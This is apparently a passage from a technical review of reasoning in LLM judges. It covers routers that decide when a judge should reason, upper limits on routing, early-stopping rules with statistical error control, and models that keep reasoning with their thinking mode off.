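In one experiment, the routers learned from data on which reasoning cost 11.2 times as much as judging without it. All of them stayed within the budget on the new data, and the version that reweighted for accuracy made the best use of it. In the other experiment, reasoning cost only 3.4 times as much on the training data. The version that reweighted for cost still stayed within the budget, but it was less accurate than the others. A developer therefore has to guess whether future cases will be cheaper or more expensive than the training data before choosing the settings.

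For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained the routers on 40,000 pairs covering general requests, maths and code, then tested them on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The table shows accuracy in percent, with cost relative to the non-reasoning mode in brackets. The budget was 4 for the Qwen3 routers and 3 for the Llama router.

| Judge | Never reasoning | RACER | Always reasoning |
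|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 72.2 (3.6) | 78.4 (19.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 85.8 (3.4) | 86.5 (6.3) |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 90.0 (3.9) | 87.9 (6.4) |
| Llama 8B pair | 67.3 | 80.9 (2.9) | 79.9 (4.1) |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a router can avoid more harm than it causes, since RACER was more accurate than reasoning about every case and used less computation. Neither comparison is fully reliable, though. The Qwen3 figures come from separate tables that may average the benchmarks differently. In a third table, RACER scores 86.7% with Qwen3-4B under the same budget, almost one percentage point higher than the figure here.

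The Llama figures come from a single table, but the two "modes" were different models, the original Llama 3.1 8B and a version that DeepSeek had retrained to reason. The retrained model may have lost some of the original's abilities. If so, part of the gain came from combining two models with different strengths, not from avoiding overthinking.

With a budget of 4, RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three other routing methods. The benchmark runs used only the reweighting for accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with the basic version, so they don't show how much of RACER's advantage comes from planning for the worst case.

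Zhang and colleagues asked the non-reasoning judges whether they needed to reason about a case. The answer was yes more than 99% of the time, so asking the judges was useless for choosing cases.

### The upper limit on routing

A perfect router would choose the better mode on every case where the two disagree. It would keep all the helpful reversals and avoid all the harmful ones, so it would fail only when both modes were wrong. In the notation of the break-even rule, where *a* is initial accuracy and *d* is the share of right verdicts that reasoning spoils:

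upper limit = accuracy when always reasoning + *ad*

Routing can therefore improve on reasoning about every case by at most *ad*, the share of all cases that end in a harmful reversal. In the RewardBench comparison by Jayarao and colleagues, this limit ranged from 1.7 to 4 points across categories.

For the 8B judge from Wu and colleagues, the limits look much higher on two of the three benchmarks. The table gives the limits they report and the lower limits that follow from their routing counts.

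| Benchmark | Always reasoning | Switching | Reported limit | Limit from routing counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.9 | 92.0 | 98.9 | 94.8 |
| RM-Bench | 88.2 | 87.9 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| JudgeBench | 72.4 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 84.4 |

Switching fell 4.3 points short of the limit on RM-Bench and at least 11 points short on JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues conclude that better routing is the main remaining opportunity.

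That is probably too optimistic. When a judge must choose between A and B, exactly one of two conflicting verdicts is right, so picking the right mode every time requires knowing the right answer. The limit can be high even if the quick verdicts contain no information. If coin tosses replaced them on RM-Bench, they would be right on half of the cases that reasoning gets wrong. The limit would then be about 94%, higher than with the real quick verdicts, even though no router could use the coin tosses to improve the judge.

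Randomness in the judge's output can raise the limit further. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, distinguishes a router that sees all the answers before choosing from one that has to commit beforehand. Suppose the quick mode is right on a given case with probability *p*₁ and the reasoning mode with probability *p*₂. If the runs are independent:

best result when choosing beforehand = max(*p*₁, *p*₂)

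best result when choosing afterwards = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

On a close case where each mode is right half the time, the first is 50% and the second 75%. The extra 25 points come from having two attempts and knowing which one succeeded. This effect disappears if the quick verdict is always the more likely letter, because that verdict is then always right or always wrong on a given case.

The effect is often small when models solve problems. Chen found that, with 11 models to choose from, it added 0.4 points on grade-school maths and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), it added less than 0.6 points for groups of two or three models. Judges may be more exposed to it on close comparisons, where a guess is right half the time.

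Routers between different models also fall well short of the limit. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below it. On one benchmark, about 93% of the gap remained when they labelled each model by the majority of ten attempts, so luck explains little of the gap there. They say routers fall short because they mostly learn which models are strong overall and have trouble predicting which will succeed on a particular question.

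More training did little to change this. Lu and colleagues used over ten times as much data, larger text encoders and fuller training, which together improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points. They suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's output before deciding. For a judge, that would mean starting to reason and then deciding whether to continue.

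## Stopping a judge's reasoning early

With early stopping, a judge starts to reason, and a program ends the reasoning once more of it seems unlikely to help. A router, by contrast, decides before the judge has written anything whether it should reason at all. Early stopping could preserve a correct verdict that the judge would later abandon. In tests on maths and multiple-choice questions, however, it has mostly saved tokens while slightly reducing accuracy. Hardly any tests have been done on judges, and in the most direct one, longer reasoning consistently made reward models more accurate.

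### Reading a verdict before the reasoning ends

Most stopping methods depend on forced answers, for which a program cuts the reasoning short and makes the judge answer. A binary verdict is convenient here because it takes only one letter. The program reads the raw scores *z* that the model gives to A and B and turns them into a probability:

*P*(A) = exp(*z*_A/*T*) / [exp(*z*_A/*T*) + exp(*z*_B/*T*)]

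The temperature *T* is a constant fitted on labelled cases so that, for example, verdicts given with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The program can take this reading at any point, discard it and let the reasoning continue. A maths answer is harder to read this way, because the model must write several tokens and can express the same number in different ways.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured the probability their models gave each option before and after reasoning. The models apply written rules, such as a policy on data exports, to particular cases. In one case, the 27-billion-parameter model initially gave a probability of 0.57 to escalating a request and 0.41 to approving it. It then reasoned for 159 tokens, found an exception in the policy and correctly chose approval. Over all the cases it reasoned about, the model corrected 1,783 initial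 errors and introduced 94. These cases suit step-by-step checking unusually well, so a judge would probably correct fewer errors for each one it introduced.

When a judge chooses between A and B, a verdict that stays the same over several checkpoints is weaker evidence that the judge has settled than an unchanged numeric answer would be, because two random guesses between A and B agree half the time.

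### Four ways to decide when to stop

The simplest method gives every case the same thinking budget:

1. Let the judge reason until it finishes or reaches the limit.
2. If it finishes, keep its own verdict.
3. If it reaches the limit, close the reasoning and force a verdict.
4. Cap the remaining output at a few tokens.

The cap is necessary because a model sometimes keeps reasoning after its reasoning has been closed. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model asked for its final answer sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* checks for this by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm" after the stop.

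*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of token budget matters. Qwen3-32B had to work out Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. When forced to answer after 0 or 128 tokens, the model gave 99, which is Allen's age now. It gave 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and the correct answer, 109, from 512 tokens onward. Stopping at 512 would have saved about half of the 1,060 tokens the model used, but stopping at 256 would have produced an error.

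A confidence threshold adapts the length of the reasoning to each case. The program forces a verdict at regular checkpoints and ends the reasoning once the more likely letter reaches a set probability, such as 0.9. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) instead proposes stopping after a fixed number of identical forced answers in a row. Neither signal guarantees a correct answer. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence also rises in traces that end in wrong answers, although it fluctuates more than in traces that end in correct ones.

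*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower threshold on confidence, which rises as the model uses up its tokens. The model stops if its confidence is below this threshold, because it then seems unlikely to solve the problem. A judge stopped this way would be close to guessing, so the case should go to a stronger judge or a person.

A learned rule combines several signals:

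1. On labelled cases, let the judge reason to the end and force a verdict at every checkpoint.
2. Label each checkpoint according to whether it would have been a good place to stop.
3. Train a small classifier to predict these labels from information available at that checkpoint.
4. On new cases, stop when the classifier's score passes a threshold.

Whether a stopping rule can prevent overthinking depends on the label its classifier is trained to predict. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the current answer matched the final one. Just before a harmful reversal, the current answer is correct but differs from the final one, so the classifier learns to let the reasoning continue. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would reproduce every harmful reversal and save only tokens.

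Dong and colleagues count a stop as unsafe only if the current answer is wrong and full reasoning would have ended with the right one. Stopping just before the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one therefore counts as safe. Their classifier uses eight features, including the number of tokens used, the model's confidence, how long the answer has stayed the same and how often words such as "wait" appear.

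### Keeping the error rate below a chosen level

Each of these methods needs a threshold or a budget, and a threshold of 0.9 doesn't by itself show how many errors early stopping will cause. Dong and colleagues choose the threshold or budget with a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. They call a case "lost" if the early answer is wrong but full reasoning would have been right.

1. Choose the highest acceptable share of lost cases, α, and the acceptable chance, δ, of approving a setting that exceeds it. Both might be 5%.
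2. Arrange the possible settings from the most cautious to the least cautious.
3. Test them in order on *n* labelled cases, and count the number lost, *k*.
4. Calculate Pr[Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *k*], the chance of losing so few cases if the true rate were α. If this is at most δ, approve the setting and test the next one. Otherwise, end the test.
5. Use the cheapest approved setting, or let the judge finish its reasoning if that is cheaper or no setting passes.

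With both limits at 5%, a setting passes only if it loses at most one of 100 labelled cases, or at most 38 of 1,000. A small calibration set can therefore make the judge reason for longer than it needs to.

Wang and colleagues follow a similar procedure. They add a correction to the observed error rate, based on the size of the labelled set, and keep the most efficient threshold that still meets the target. Their upper threshold controls how often the model stops confidently on a wrong answer, including answers that more reasoning would not have fixed. This helps limit bad verdicts, but it doesn't isolate the errors caused by stopping early.

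The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases resemble the later ones and the judge's output is used in the same way. Zhuang and colleagues found that when one of their models checked single answers with 80% to 90% confidence, it was right 92% of the time. When they used it to pick the highest-scoring of 32 answers, the picks with the same confidence were right only 78% of the time. A threshold set on single answers could therefore be too lenient for a judge that chooses the best of many.

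### Two traces under the same threshold

In two invented cases, a judge compares two solutions to a probability problem, and answer A is correct. The program forces a verdict every 250 tokens and stops when either letter reaches a probability of 0.90. The table also shows the readings the judge would have produced if it had continued.

| Tokens of reasoning | *P*(A), harmful reversal | *P*(A), helpful reversal |
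|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 250 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.92, stop with A (right) | 0.08, stop with B (wrong) |
| 750 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 1,250, end of trace | 0.07, verdict B (wrong) | 0.96, verdict A (right) |

In the harmful case, the judge checks A's count of the possible outcomes and finds it correct. It then questions whether A skips a step in the explanation, and chooses B. Stopping the reasoning at 500 tokens keeps the correct verdict.

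In the case where longer reasoning helps, the judge favors B at first because its solution is fluent. At 500 tokens, B has a probability of 0.92, so the program stops with the wrong verdict. With more time, the judge would have counted the outcomes itself, noticed that B counts some of them twice, and changed to A.

The judge's confidence in its preferred answer is 0.62, 0.81 and 0.92 in both cases, so no confidence threshold could stop one at 500 tokens and let the other continue. Raising the threshold to 0.95 corrects the verdict in the case where longer reasoning helps, but brings back the error in the case where it hurts.

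Whether the rule pays off depends on how common each kind of case is. Among the cases it stops, let *a*ₛ be the share of verdicts that are right at that point. If the judge continued, reasoning would spoil a share *d*ₛ of the right verdicts and correct a share *r*ₛ of the wrong ones. Therefore:

change in accuracy from stopping = *a*ₛ*d*ₛ − (1 − *a*ₛ)*r*ₛ

The break-even rule also applies to stopping early, with its signs reversed and its rates measured from the stopping point. Suppose 92% of the stopped verdicts are right and more reasoning would correct half of the others. Stopping then loses 4 corrections per 100 verdicts. It raises accuracy only if continuing would have made more than 4 of the 92 right verdicts wrong, or about 4.3% of them.

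### How much accuracy early stopping can save

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* measured how often further reasoning spoils a correct answer, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving maths problems. The researchers found 379 points in the model's reasoning where it gave the correct answer if made to answer immediately, then let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, so all the wrong answers came from the other 31.

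They also calculated the effect of a perfect rule, which would use the correct answers to stop each trace at its best checkpoint. It would raise accuracy by 1.8 points for this model and by 2.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters, while using 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical rules they tried raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. Early stopping might help judges more, especially on close comparisons, but with binary verdicts, a perfect rule's measured gain would include traces stopped on lucky guesses.

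Stopping at a bad moment can make answers much less accurate. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and named a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time, but when the model continued reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time. A judge may be similarly unreliable when it has just restated the argument for a wrong answer and has not yet checked it.

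According to the same study, the accuracy of long traces is a poor basis for choosing a budget. Accuracy among the small model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but the traces that continued through that range improved by 8.5 points. The overall figure fell because traces for easier problems finished early, leaving the harder ones.

### Tests on maths and multiple-choice questions

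Datta and colleagues tested their learned rule on multiple choice, numeric maths and search queries, but reported no such test for tool selection, where the model's choice almost never changed. With Qwen3-4B, the rule saved about 500 tokens per question on multiple choice and maths and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on maths lowered accuracy by about 4%. Stopping at random did worse for the same savings. A single classifier trained on data from all four tasks, including tool selection, worked about as well as a separate one for each tested task, which is encouraging for judges that handle mixed cases.

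Dong and colleagues compared their learned rule with a fixed budget on five sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Both methods had to keep lost cases below 5%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B as percentages.

| Questions | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, learned rule | Tokens saved, learned rule | Tokens saved, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 96.8 | 93.9 | 50.6 | 33.6 |
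| Competition maths | 93.8 | 91.4 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| General multiple choice | 82.3 | 79.6 | 19.2 | 33.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 63.0 | 62.3 | 19.2 | 4.7 |

The learned rule saved more tokens on maths, but the fixed budget did better on general multiple choice. Full reasoning gets 18% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and stopping early on those can't lose a right answer. On the science questions, some correct answers settle very late, so a single budget for every question has to be long. Across all 15 combinations of model and question set, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens and the fixed budget saved 20.5%.

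Rules based on only one signal, such as confidence or an unchanged answer, did worse. Even the best of four such rules, chosen during calibration, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. Developers of judges should therefore compare any confidence threshold with a plain token limit as well as with unlimited reasoning.

Checking the answer repeatedly can also cost more than it saves, because some providers charge for rereading the whole trace at each checkpoint. The learned rule checked at up to 14 points, and when rereading was priced at a quarter of the rate for generated text, the fixed budget beat it in every combination.

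The error limits often failed on new kinds of questions. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one set of questions and used it on another, it lost more than 5% of cases in 18 of 44 pairings. Recalibrating on the new questions fixed this. A judge calibrated on maths answers would need new labelled cases before it could reliably stop early when judging code or safety.

Wang and colleagues tested four open models on competition maths, science questions and maths problems with images. In their main check, they set the thresholds for Qwen3-8B using only 50 competition problems, and repeated this with 40 random samples. The error rate on the remaining problems stayed below the target when they corrected for sample size, but often exceeded it when they didn't. The corrected thresholds set on competition maths also worked on science questions. This is a better result than in the 44 pairings,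 but it comes from far fewer comparisons. The lower threshold was most useful when at least half of the problems were beyond the model's ability.

A different model can also answer from an unfinished trace. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gave partial traces to Jev, a decision model that outputs only probabilities. On five multiple-choice benchmarks with a budget of 1,500 tokens, Jev's answers were 4.1 points more accurate than the reasoning models' own forced answers. Part of the gain probably comes from Jev's own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% with no trace, compared with 65.5% for forced answers after 500 tokens.

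None of these tests involved judging. Multiple choice is the closest in form, since the model picks from a short list, so its token savings are the best guide to what a pairwise judge might save. The error limits are harder to apply to judging because they require known correct verdicts, which exist for maths and code but are uncertain when people disagree about which answer is better. Wang and colleagues also say that current confidence signals aren't good enough for early stopping on tasks with less structured reasoning, which would include many judgments of style and helpfulness.

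### The few tests on judges

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tested reward models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on RewardBench with fixed limits on reasoning length. If a model hadn't finished reasoning at the limit, the researchers cut off its trace and allowed only a little more output. Accuracy rose consistently with the limit at all three sizes, which is direct evidence against the idea that lower limits generally make judges more accurate. But the results are averages, so they don't show how many verdicts changed from correct to wrong as the limit increased.

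*Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) cuts off a judge's explanation after the verdict, rather than the reasoning before it. The judge is a small verifier that checks a coding assistant's report against the evidence and lists any unsupported claims. An empty list means that the report passed, so the method stops the verifier as soon as it has either left the list empty or begun its first entry. On 2,015 reports, this cut processing time by 85%, with an F1 score of 83.43, compared with 83.41 for the full output.

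*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop consulting more judges, which can also make a panel's probabilities less reliable. The method doesn't shorten any judge's reasoning.

No published study appears to have used a confidence threshold, a learned rule or a risk-controlled rule to stop a judge partway through its reasoning. Results from safety classifiers suggest one difficulty with confidence thresholds. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared a classifier that reasons about whether text is harmful with a small one that answers directly. When both had to keep false alarms very low, the reasoning classifier missed many more harmful texts, because its probabilities had moved towards the extremes. If a judge's probabilities also move towards the extremes early in its reasoning, a threshold will stop the reasoning whether the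 verdict is right or wrong.

### Reasoning that continues outside the budget

Limiting a judge's thinking may not stop it from reasoning in the text before its answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode of several models, or set it to the minimum where they could not switch it off, and examined the text before each answer. About 5% of the responses to yes-or-no questions contained explicit reasoning, compared with 46% for multiple-choice questions and nearly all responses to open questions. GPT-5.5 labelled the responses and agreed with human annotators on 98.8% of a sample.

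One of their experiments closely resembles right-or-wrong marking. They rewrote multiple-choice questions with numeric answers as yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer was correct. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B still reasoned visibly in 37% of its responses, for example by setting up an equation and solving it before saying yes, compared with 87% for the original multiple-choice versions. Comparing judges with thinking on and off may therefore understate the effect of reasoning, because the "off" judge often does some reasoning too. The 10-token limit that Laddha and colleagues set for quick verdicts largely avoids this problem.

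A strict instruction to answer without reasoning reduced visible reasoning to 0.1% on yes-or-no questions and 5% on multiple choice. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions hardly changed. On open questions, 62% of responses still contained reasoning, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

When Lei and colleagues forced an answer by supplying its opening words, the accuracy of four models on yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 74.7%, although the strict instruction had barely changed it. Some of the loss may come from malformed answers. But if forcing a verdict can make it less accurate, an experimenter who relies on forced verdicts may underestimate the judge's initial accuracy and credit the later reasoning with corrections it didn't make.
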